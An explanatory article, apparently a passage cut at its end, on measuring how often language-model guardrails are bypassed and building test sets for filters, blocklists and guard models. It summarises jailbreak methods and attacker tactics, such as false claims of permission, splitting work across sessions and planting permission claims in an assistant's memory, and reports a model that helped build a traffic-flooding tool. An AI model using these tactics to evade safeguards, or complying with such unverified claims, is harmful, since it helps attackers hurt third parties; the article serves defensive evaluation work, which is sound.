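# Measuring how often language-model guardrails are bypassed, and keeping blocklists effective

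## What guardrails, filters, blocklists and allowlists do

A guardrail is any check around a language model that blocks, changes or flags the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Companies that build products on language models use guardrails to keep out unwanted material, from weapon-making instructions to a competitor's brand name. Many guardrails are content filters, which allow or block text using a list of terms, a trained classifier or a second language model. A bypass occurs when harmful content gets past a filter. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a protected model give help that it should refuse. Whoever runs a filter needs to measure how often bypasses happen and keep the filter working as language, attackers and products change, and both tasks require knowing what happens to a single request.

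### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chat assistant. An input filter checks the question first. If it passes, it goes to the language model, whose developer has trained it to refuse some requests. An output filter then checks the model's answer or refusal before the customer sees it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this chain as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. It defines a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the first filter, the answer passes the second, and the answer is harmful. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, adds another place to check, inside the model's computation while it produces the answer.

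Two filters in a row catch more attacks than one, but fewer than multiplying their miss rates suggests. In one test by Xin and colleagues, an optimisation-based attack (software that keeps revising a prompt until it works) drew harmful answers from the open model Mistral-7B 98% of the time without a filter. An OpenAI moderation classifier flagged 49% of the attack prompts and 47% of the answers. If the misses at the two stages had been unrelated, about 27% of the attempts (0.51 × 0.53) would have got past both. The measured figure was 37%, so prompts that got past the input check were more likely than others to produce answers that also got past the output check.

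Some developers therefore use one filter to check both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for its Claude models. For every exchange, a probe that takes little compute examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which takes more compute and examines the request and answer together, because an answer that looks innocent alone can look plainly harmful beside the question that prompted it. A false alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to this classifier, so the system can tolerate many of them. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

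"Blocked" can mean several things, and a tester has to find out which applies. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure returns an error when a prompt matches a blocklist. When an answer matches, Azure cuts it off at the match and returns the ordinary success code with a note that the filter acted. A test script that counts only errors would record that truncated answer as delivered. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a request that triggers a biology classifier goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, rather than being refused outright. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request and refuses some without sending them to a substitute model. OpenAI lets the customer decide what to block. Its moderation service returns scores for the prompt and the answer while the model generates as usual. If the application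 streams the answer, the output scores arrive only once the whole text is complete, when the user may already have read it.

### What a word list matches

A blocklist is a list of words, patterns, addresses or commands that the system refuses, while allowing everything else. Products differ in what they count as a match. Google Cloud's *Enum SafetySettings.PhraseMatchStrategy (0.98.0)*, a reference page for its chatbot-building service, describes two rules. Under partial matching, the default, the banned phrase "foo" matches "afoobar" because the letters occur somewhere in the text. Under word matching, "foo" matches "a foo bar" but not "foobar". If an operator bans "kill" under partial matching, the filter also blocks a job-seeker who asks how to list "skills" on a CV. Word matching would allow that question, but it would also allow "killing" unless the operator added that word to the list.

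Other services have different rules for entries and matches. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter in Amazon's Bedrock service, which looks for exact matches in prompts and answers. Customers can add up to 10,000 entries. Those added through the web console can be at most three words long, which is enough to name a thing but too short to describe most requests. Microsoft lets Azure customers mark each entry as exact text or as a regular expression, a pattern that can cover many spellings. Stream, which sells moderation tools for chat applications, ignores capitalization and neighbouring punctuation, so the entry "dogs" matches "Dogs,". Its filter does not match parts of words.

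None of these rules takes meaning into account. Microsoft's example uses a blocklist called "pizza". If that word were its only entry, the list would block a question about the history of pizza but allow an order for a large Margherita. Attackers exploit this limitation by altering the text to avoid a match.

### Failing open and failing closed

Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist lists what the system permits, and the system refuses everything else. Stream offers both for web links. Its domain blocklist stops links to listed domains, whatever the rest of the address, while its domain allowlist permits links to listed domains and "Blocks everything else."

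When a new website is on neither list, a blocklist lets links to it through even if the site is a scam (it fails open), while an allowlist stops them even if the site belongs to a hospital (it fails closed). An operator who relies on complaints will hear mostly about gaps in the allowlist, because those interrupt people's legitimate work. Someone who benefits from a gap in the blocklist has good reason not to report the bypass.

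Allowlists work when operators can list every permitted item, such as the addresses an assistant may email or the commands it may run. Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so for free text operators have to use a blocklist, a statistical filter or both.

### Classifiers and guard models

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of matching text against a list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts and label them under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's moderation service scores text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. The operator then picks a threshold, the score above which the filter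 blocks. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to using these scores in NVIDIA's guardrail software, includes a sample rule that acts when the violence score exceeds 0.5.

OpenAI advises customers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, since even a polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses something harmful. The company also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration, so a threshold can become outdated even if no one changes it. A moderation check also sometimes returns an error instead of scores. NVIDIA's sample rule treats a missing violence score as zero, so the classifier check fails open and lets the text through.

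A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Some recent ones take a written policy as part of their input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy and the text together and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a traditional classifier would need new training. This flexibility matters most when the same act is fine in one setting and forbidden in another. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies guard models for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and notes that sending a document may be routine in one application and a violation in another. The verdict also depends on the policy's wording, since a failed attempt at an operation breaks a rule against attempting it but not a rule against completing it.

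Despite this flexibility, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that running the model on everything is slow and takes a lot of compute. When OpenAI gave the larger version several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right, it scored 46.3%. This is a strict measure, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored only 43.2%, but the results show that models given written policies often fail to apply them all correctly. For some subjects, including biology, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier, then uses a slower reasoning model on the text it flags.

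### Why operators still keep lists

Blocklists are simpler than models that can apply a policy, but they are still useful for blocking specific terms. Microsoft tells Azure customers that its AI classifiers are enough for most moderation, and offers custom blocklists for terms specific to one customer's business. Comparing strings takes almost no computing, whereas OpenAI has in some launches devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. A blocklist match is also easier to explain than a classifier's score, such as 0.83 for violence, because the Azure service returns the matching entry and the list it came from. The operator can see why a text was stopped and delete the entry if it was a mistake.

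Operators can also update blocklists quickly. An edit to an Azure blocklist usually takes effect within five minutes. When a slur or fraudulent web address starts circulating, the operator can block it before anyone has labelled training examples.

An Azure setting lets the operator stop the service's analysis as soon as the blocklist matches. This saves work but leaves no classifier scores for that text, so the operator cannot tell from the logs whether the classifier would have caught it anyway, and therefore whether the blocklist entry adds anything. Leaving the setting off for a sample of traffic provides the scores needed to check.

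### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever its method, a filter that either blocks or passes can do four things: catch a harmful request, miss a harmful request, pass a harmless one or block a harmless one. Suppose a tester sends it 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
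| Harmless requests | 5 (wrongly blocked) | 95 (rightly passed) | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, here 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%. Precision is the share of blocked items that were harmful, here 80 / (80 + 5), or about 94%. The filter missed 20 of the 100 harmful items, so its bypass rate on this test is 20%, though researchers define a bypass in more than one way.

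Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, so they stay the same if the tester sends more of one kind of request, provided the requests themselves are similar. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the mix. If the same filter screens 10,000 requests of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80, but it now blocks 5% of the 9,900 harmless requests, which is 495. Precision drops to 80 / 575, about 14%, so most of the requests it blocks are harmless. The filter is no worse than before; precision dropped because harmful requests are rarer.

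The same caution applies to the figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Each figure summarises precision and recall across all thresholds for one category, with 1 as the best possible score. The figures range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of such a gap can arise because some categories are rarer than others in the test data. Still, a developer who needs to detect threats can't judge the model by its score for sexual content.

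Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, shows even less about the kinds of errors a guard model makes. Feng and colleagues ran several guard models on 1,000 test cases, and their published percentages are consistent with an even split between violations and permitted behaviour. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and DynaGuard-8B had similar accuracy, at 59% and 64%, but made very different errors. Working back from precision and recall, the first caught 137 of 500 violations, missing nearly three quarters, and wrongly flagged 47 of 500 permitted cases. The second caught 365 violations but wrongly flagged 224 permitted cases, almost half. Precision alone can be just as misleading. On a second benchmark, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B reached 100% precision, with no false alarms, but caught only 2.25% of the violations.

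## Deciding which bypass rate to measure

A filter tested alone has one bypass rate, the share of harmful items it lets through. A product can stop a harmful request at several points, so there are several correct ways to measure how often harmful content gets through. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a chat assistant with a filter on each side. The input filter stops 800. The model refuses 120 of the remaining 200 and gives harmful answers to the other 80. The output filter stops 50 of those answers, and the user receives 30.

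| Stage | Arriving | Stopped | Getting past | Share getting past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 1,000 requests | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Model | 200 requests | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Output filter | 80 harmful answers | 50 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Whole chain | 1,000 requests | 970 | 30 | 3% |

The input bypass rate is 20%, the output bypass rate is 37.5% and the end-to-end success rate is 3%, all from the same test. An operator choosing between two input filters needs the input bypass rate, because the end-to-end rate also depends on the model. If the operator switches to a model that answers 160 of the 200 requests that pass the input filter, and the output filter still misses 37.5% of the answers, users receive 60 harmful answers instead of 30, although the input filter works as before. Someone deciding whether to launch the product needs the end-to-end rate.

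The output filter's bypass rate should be the number of harmful answers it misses divided by the total number of harmful answers. Dividing its 30 misses by 1,000 requests would give 3% and would credit the output filter for requests that the input filter or the model stopped.

Published names for these rates vary, so a reader has to check each paper's definition. Wang and colleagues call a filter's miss rate the "pass guardrail rate" and use "attack success rate" only for the share of attempts that also draw a harmful answer from the model. *SelfGrader* (2026), which describes a jailbreak detector, reports both figures in the same way. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls the share of attacks that get past the guard the "defense failure rate".

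The rate at which prompts pass a filter can be much higher than the rate at which they produce harmful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna-7B. One of them, a statistical check for odd-looking text, blocked none of 100 plain harmful requests and none of 100 fluent prompts that a search program had optimised to draw out harmful answers, so its bypass rate was 100% in both tests. But only 7% of the plain requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 74% of the optimised prompts, because the model itself refused most of the plain requests.

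In the worked example, multiplying the three stage rates gives the end-to-end rate (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.03) only because each rate covers just the items that the previous stage let through. Testers who measure the parts separately can't simply multiply their results, so they need to test the whole system to get an end-to-end rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards one at a time, and 47% of the harmful requests succeeded against every one of the six. When they attacked the six assembled into one system, 57% succeeded.

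### Four formulas with one denominator

Xin and colleagues define four rates. Each test item has a harmful goal G and an attack prompt P built to achieve it. F(x) is 1 if the filter flags the text x and 0 if it doesn't. J is 1 if the judge (GPT-4 in their case) classifies the model's answer as achieving G. N is the number of harmful goals.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Input detection rate | items with F(P) = 1, divided by N |
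| Output detection rate | items with F(LLM(P)) = 1, divided by N |
| Pass rate | items with F(P) = 0 and F(LLM(P)) = 0, divided by N |
| Attack success rate | items with J(G, LLM(P)) = 1, divided by N |

The output formula uses the model's answer to every prompt, including prompts that the input filter would have stopped in a live product. The output bypass rate in the worked example covers only harmful answers that reach the output filter, so it does not equal one minus the output detection rate.

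The pass rate counts everything that neither check flagged, including refusals and useless answers, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. In one test, an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction had a success rate of 0.00 against Qwen2.5-7B. The pass rate for OpenAI's moderation filter was still 27%, although practically nothing that passed was harmful.

The attack success rate errs the other way, because it ignores the filters. An end-to-end success requires both a harmful answer and no flag at either stage, so its rate cannot exceed the smaller of the attack success rate and the pass rate, or fall below their sum minus 100%. For the optimisation-based attack on Mistral-7B described earlier (98% attack success, 37% pass rate), the end-to-end rate must therefore be between 35% and 37%. For the same attack on Llama-2-7B (17% attack success, 57% pass rate), it could be between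 zero and 17%. Finding the exact rate requires counting the attacks that both succeed and go undetected. Xin and colleagues chart this for Mistral-7B, splitting successful and failed attacks into detected and undetected.

### "Caught by at least one filter"

Xin and colleagues built their test set by merging five existing collections of harmful prompts and removing those with overlapping meanings. This left 417 prompts in ten categories of misuse, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They ran ten attacks and six filters, with seven language models as targets. Their main finding was that nearly every attack technique can be detected by at least one filter, so studies that tested models without filters may have overstated how well the attacks work in practice.

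The phrase "at least one filter" makes this sound stronger than it is. The study also measured how the filters handled the same topics with no jailbreak involved:

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

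PromptGuard, as configured in this study, flagged every prompt. It therefore caught every attack, but an operator who blocked everything that any of the six filters flagged would also have blocked all the harmless prompts.

Without PromptGuard, running the other five filters together would still block at least 14% of the harmless prompts. The figure would be 14% if the filters all made their mistakes on the same prompts, 43% if their mistakes never overlapped, and about 36% if the mistakes were unrelated (1 − 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.86). Xin and colleagues did not test the filters together, so their data can't show which figure is closest. Their harmless prompts were also deliberately difficult (one asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved), so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

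The results better support a more modest version of the finding, that an operator would not need all six filters to stop most of these attacks. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as the only filter, let through less than 10% of the prompts in nearly every pairing of attack and model. However, it also blocked 14% of harmless prompts of this kind, which is a high error rate.

Two later studies combined safeguards and measured the downside directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts, matched to harmful ones, to Vicuna-7B. With no safeguards, the model refused 8%. When seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The system combining all seven refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the seven change the prompt or the model's instructions instead of only blocking, and together those changes led to refusals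 that neither caused alone.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found much lower false positive rates. They protected two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which refused any of 250 harmless prompts when unprotected. A stack of four guards wrongly blocked 7% to 8% of those prompts and reduced attack success by 92% to 96%. A pair of guards wrongly blocked only 1.2% and reduced attack success by 85% to 90%. The pair included a PromptGuard model, so the 100% false positive rate that Xin and colleagues measured evidently depends on the version, threshold and prompts they used. How quickly false alarms accumulate as guards are added depends on which guards they are, so an operator has to measure false alarms on the same assembled system used to measure the bypass rate.

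### One try or many

The worked example used one try per request, but an attacker can try again, and the one-try rate doesn't determine how often repeated tries succeed. If each try has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.03)^k, which is 78% for 50 tries. If instead 3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 50 tries is still 3%. In one of many intermediate cases, 30% of requests have a 10% chance per try and the rest have none. The one-try rate is again 3%, but at least one of 50 tries succeeds for about 30% of requests.

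Luo and Han describe the two ways of counting repeated tries. The average rate is the number of successful tries divided by the total number of tries. The other rate, often written ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds. Suppose 100 requests are tried 50 times each, and 150 of the 5,000 tries succeed. The average rate is 3%. The ASR@50 could be as low as 3%, if all the successes came from three requests, or as high as 100%, if every request succeeded at least once.

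Both patterns appear in their results for plain harmful requests, sent without any jailbreak or added filter. The figures are the percentage of 100 harmful goals achieved at least once:

| Tries allowed per goal | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% |

With enough tries, Vicuna failed on almost every goal, but stopping at five would have missed two-fifths of those failures. Five tries would have characterised GPT-4o fairly well, because it kept refusing nearly all the goals it had refused in the first five.

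An input filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once, so retrying helps only if the attacker changes the wording. Repeating the same prompt may get past an output filter, because the model may word its answer differently each time, even when the operator has turned off random sampling. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to always choose the most likely next token, and 6.3% of the responses still changed. A tester who reports a rate for 50 tries should therefore say whether each try used the same prompt or a new one.

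Measuring a thousand tries per request is expensive, so some researchers estimate the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and describe the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. From a measured rate at n tries, they estimate the rate at a larger number N as follows:

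ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the number of successes on each request. When many requests have almost no chance of success, α is small and the rate climbs slowly. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that about 80% will succeed within 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

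The estimate applies only to the combination of attack, model, judge and requests that produced the data. It also assumes that every request has some chance of success, however small, so the predicted rate eventually approaches 100%. That assumption would be wrong for a filter that always blocks certain requests.

The number of tries can change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng, Liu and colleagues found that one attack against GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another with one try, but a higher rate with 15. An operator who ranks threats by their one-try rates may therefore work on the wrong one first.

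### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two rates makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity. They give the analogy of medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. They found comparisons with the same flaw in published work on jailbreaks.

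One came from a study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method against the model Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established rival. The new method sampled 392 answers to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The rival optimised a prompt over 500 steps but then produced only one answer. The first figure is therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, while the second is a one-shot rate. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the published figures can't show which method would do better with equal tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well, using prompts from different stages of its optimisation.

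Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how repetition alone affects the bypass rate. An earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries for each request, to a baseline of plain requests sent once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline rate was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, using a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and the rate rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had scored 0.88, and most had scored below 0.6.

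The result is limited because Llama 2 is an old model and the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, which makes high scores easier to reach. Still, much of the elaborate methods' apparent advantage may have come from having more tries. A tester who reports a best-of-50 rate for an attack should also send the plain request 50 times and report that rate beside it.

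Their experiments also show why a one-shot rate can hide a change in risk. On 100 harmful requests, the average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% across most of the sampling settings they tried, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the answers became more random. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

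Bypass rates can also differ in whether the attacker must use the same method for every request. Suppose one prompt template succeeds on half of the harmful requests and a second succeeds on the other half. If the tester counts a request as bypassed when either template works, the success rate is 100%. If the tester reports the rate for the best single template, it is 50%. The first rate applies to an attacker who can switch templates, and the second shows how often one template circulating online would work. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both rates.

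Comparing bypass rates across categories of harm can also mislead. A filter may have a 5% bypass rate for fraud and a 15% rate for hate speech simply because the hate-speech prompts were harder. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the requests in each category represent what real users send, since the rates then describe what happens in actual use.

Some studies use a denominator other than harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports how many high-risk vulnerabilities paid testers found per thousand queries. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with each answer rated on a scoring guide as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against an older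 system, or about 0.019 per thousand, and two in 226,000 queries against a newer design, or about 0.009 per thousand.

This rate is useful for comparing systems that received different amounts of testing, because it divides by the number of queries. It does not measure the chance that a harmful request succeeds, because most of the queries were part of a search. Once the search succeeded, the attacker had a method that worked on at least six of the eight questions. The rate of 0.019 per thousand therefore cannot be converted into an end-to-end success rate like the 3% in the worked example.

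### What a reported rate must state

A usable report of the worked example would read: "Of 1,000 different harmful requests, each sent once, 30 (3%) ended in a harmful answer delivered to the user." It would also give the model, both filters, their versions and thresholds, and the test date. The quoted sentence specifies the item (a request), the denominator (all 1,000), the number of attempts (one) and the stage (after every safeguard). For an output bypass rate, the item would be a harmful answer and the denominator 80.

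The system version needs care because an operator may not control it. OpenAI, for example, keeps upgrading the model behind its moderation service. Luo and Han note that providers may also apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules. A tester who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account could therefore measure a stricter system than ordinary users have. The report should also describe the account and any special arrangement with the provider.

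Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. Readers usually can't fill these gaps afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records. A tester can avoid the problem by logging every attempt separately, with the request ID, the attempt number, the exact prompt, each filter's verdict, the model's answer and the judge's decision. For a live chain, that log is enough to recalculate the input, output and end-to-end rates, for one try or for many. To learn what the output filter would have done with requests that the input filter stopped, the tester has to rerun them with the input filter off.

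## Building the test set

A bypass rate describes only the items in the test. To build a test that fits a product, the operator writes down the policy and draws harmful items from each of its rules. The operator then pairs each harmful item with a harmless one on the same topic, adds a sample of ordinary traffic, and keeps part of the collection secret. Downloading a published list of harmful prompts instead of writing a policy saves work, but the test then uses someone else's definition of harm.

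### Starting from the policy

Chouldechova and colleagues audited part of the published list of 160 requests that Junjie Chu's team used in the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods described earlier. The list has ten requests in each of 16 categories of forbidden use, which are based on the usage policies of large AI companies. For "Political Activities", Chu's team reported attack success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. The auditors compared the ten requests in this category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Only one would clearly break the policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

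Most of the problems came from how the requests were worded. They tend to ask whether the model can do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. One asks for help producing many social media posts for a political campaign but doesn't name a candidate or issue. Llama 3 asked for more information, which doesn't break any rule.

Test designers would call this a failure of face validity, meaning that the items don't look like examples of what the test should measure. Such items can make a good filter look bad. A filter that blocked the one clear violation and passed the other nine requests would have a measured bypass rate of 90%, even though it made no mistakes on a narrow reading of the policy. Adding more requests of the same kind would make the figure more precise without making it a better measure of bypasses.

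Writing the policy before the test set lets the tester label each harmful item with the rule it breaks and drop any item that breaks none. Borderline items are worth keeping in a separate file, because each one shows where the policy needs clarifying.

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed this order on a large scale. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. They then used language models with weak safety training to write texts that broke a given rule. When they tested 19 guardrails on these texts, the same guardrail often did well under one set of rules and badly under another. LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations but only 4% of the violations of rules taken from the EU AI Act. An operator with unusual rules can't expect a general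 benchmark to reveal such a gap. Since language models both extracted the rules and wrote the items, anyone copying the method should also read a sample of items for each rule.

The test set should include both plain requests and requests disguised by an attack for each rule, with separate results for the two. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that LlamaGuard caught 97% of direct harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks. A combined rate would mostly reflect how many of each the tester included.

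### Two kinds of harmless item

A matched harmless item is on the same topic as a harmful one but doesn't break the rule. If a rule forbids help with insider trading, the harmful item might ask how to hide trades made before a merger announcement, and the harmless one might ask how regulators detect such trades. A filter that blocks both is reacting to the topic. Counting the pairs in which the filter handles both items correctly reveals this, because a filter that blocks everything about insider trading has perfect recall but gets no pairs right.

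Results from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, suggest that a test set with disguised harmful requests also needs harmless requests in the same disguises. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first plain and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% overall, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it contains. A tester can check for this by putting harmless requests into the same disguises. If the filter blocks those as well, it is reacting to the disguise and may miss harmful requests in a new one.

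Because matched items are deliberately difficult, the tester also needs a sample of the product's own traffic to estimate the everyday false positive rate. Harmless text from elsewhere is a poor substitute. Fomin tested one type of classifier on a collection of everyday instructions and on a collection of office emails, each time training a new copy on all the study's other data. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions and 17% of the emails. If the operator of an email assistant tested only on the instructions, they would expect almost no false alarms. Real traffic also contains some harmful requests, so someone has to read each flagged item before counting it as a mistake.

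### What real attackers write

Researchers have built jailbreaks out of role-play, ciphers and pictures made of letters. Evidence of what criminals type is much scarcer. Some of the best comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos. It analyzes prompt logs left behind by attackers who were using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

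Talos found that the attackers usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target machines, and others said the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Some attackers split a project across several sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. One wrote the claim of permission into the assistant's stored memory, where it applied to every later session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

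A test for a coding assistant should therefore include prompts that simply claim permission, although these are hard to pair with harmless items because an honest security tester may write exactly the same words as a criminal. The text alone can't determine the label, so the policy has to state what proof of permission is enough, and each test item has to include or omit that proof.

The logs are also a reason to use whole tasks as test items. In one case, a model helped an attacker build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and began to object only after delivering a basic version. A test that scored each message separately would count the later objections as successes, although the attacker already had the tool. The MLCommons benchmark uses single messages, so it can't measure this kind of failure.

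Careful attackers are probably underrepresented in the sample because, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the logs online by accident. The logs also come from coding tools, so we can learn little from them about how people ask chat assistants about weapons or self-harm. Talos mostly describes individual cases, so its analysis is more useful for choosing which attacks to include than for deciding how many of each.

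### Public prompts and new prompts

A filter's developer can download the same public prompts that a tester uses. If those prompts enter the training data, the filter may recognise them without being any better at recognising harm, a problem researchers call contamination. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a possible case, in which a detector from the company ProtectAI made no errors on a test set that overlapped with public data. The detector may have memorised the overlapping prompts, but an easy test could also explain the perfect score.

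Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this problem in ten guard models. The test had 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The table gives the share of prompts that five of the models classified correctly:

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
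| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy (85.3%) and the largest drop. Young suggests contamination as a possible explanation but acknowledges that the data can't prove it.

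About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that passed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. This difference in mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Its published accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts implies that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

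Difficulty is a more serious problem. Many of the public prompts, such as a request for software that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, state their purpose openly, while most of the new prompts present the request as business or research. The public prompts also varied widely in difficulty. Across all ten models, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard public collection, but 57% on jailbreaks that had circulated online in 2022 and 2023. Developers had had about two years to train on those jailbreaks, so filters won't necessarily catch a prompt just because it is public.

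Some of the new prompts may also lack face validity. One of Young's examples is a question any employee might ask, about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but it isn't necessarily a mistake for a guard model to let this question through.

The margin of error for the 145 new prompts is about 8 percentage points. Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to be chance, but the order of the three best scores on the new prompts (51.0%, 49.7% and 46.9%) could easily change with another sample. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is not a good filter, even though its score dropped by only 6.5 points. It classified only about half of the harmful prompts correctly in either group and apparently gave no usable verdict on more than a third of them, sometimes because it answered the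 request instead of classifying it.

Young's results are good evidence that a high score on public prompts doesn't carry over to subtler attacks, but much weaker evidence of contamination. To test for contamination, a tester could write a new prompt to match each public one, with the same kind of request, framing and length. If a filter catches the public prompts more often than the new ones, contamination is the most likely reason.

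### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin isolated the effect of familiarity by controlling which datasets the classifiers trained on. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Normally, a researcher pools the datasets, trains on part of the pool and tests on the rest, so the classifier has seen texts from every source. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

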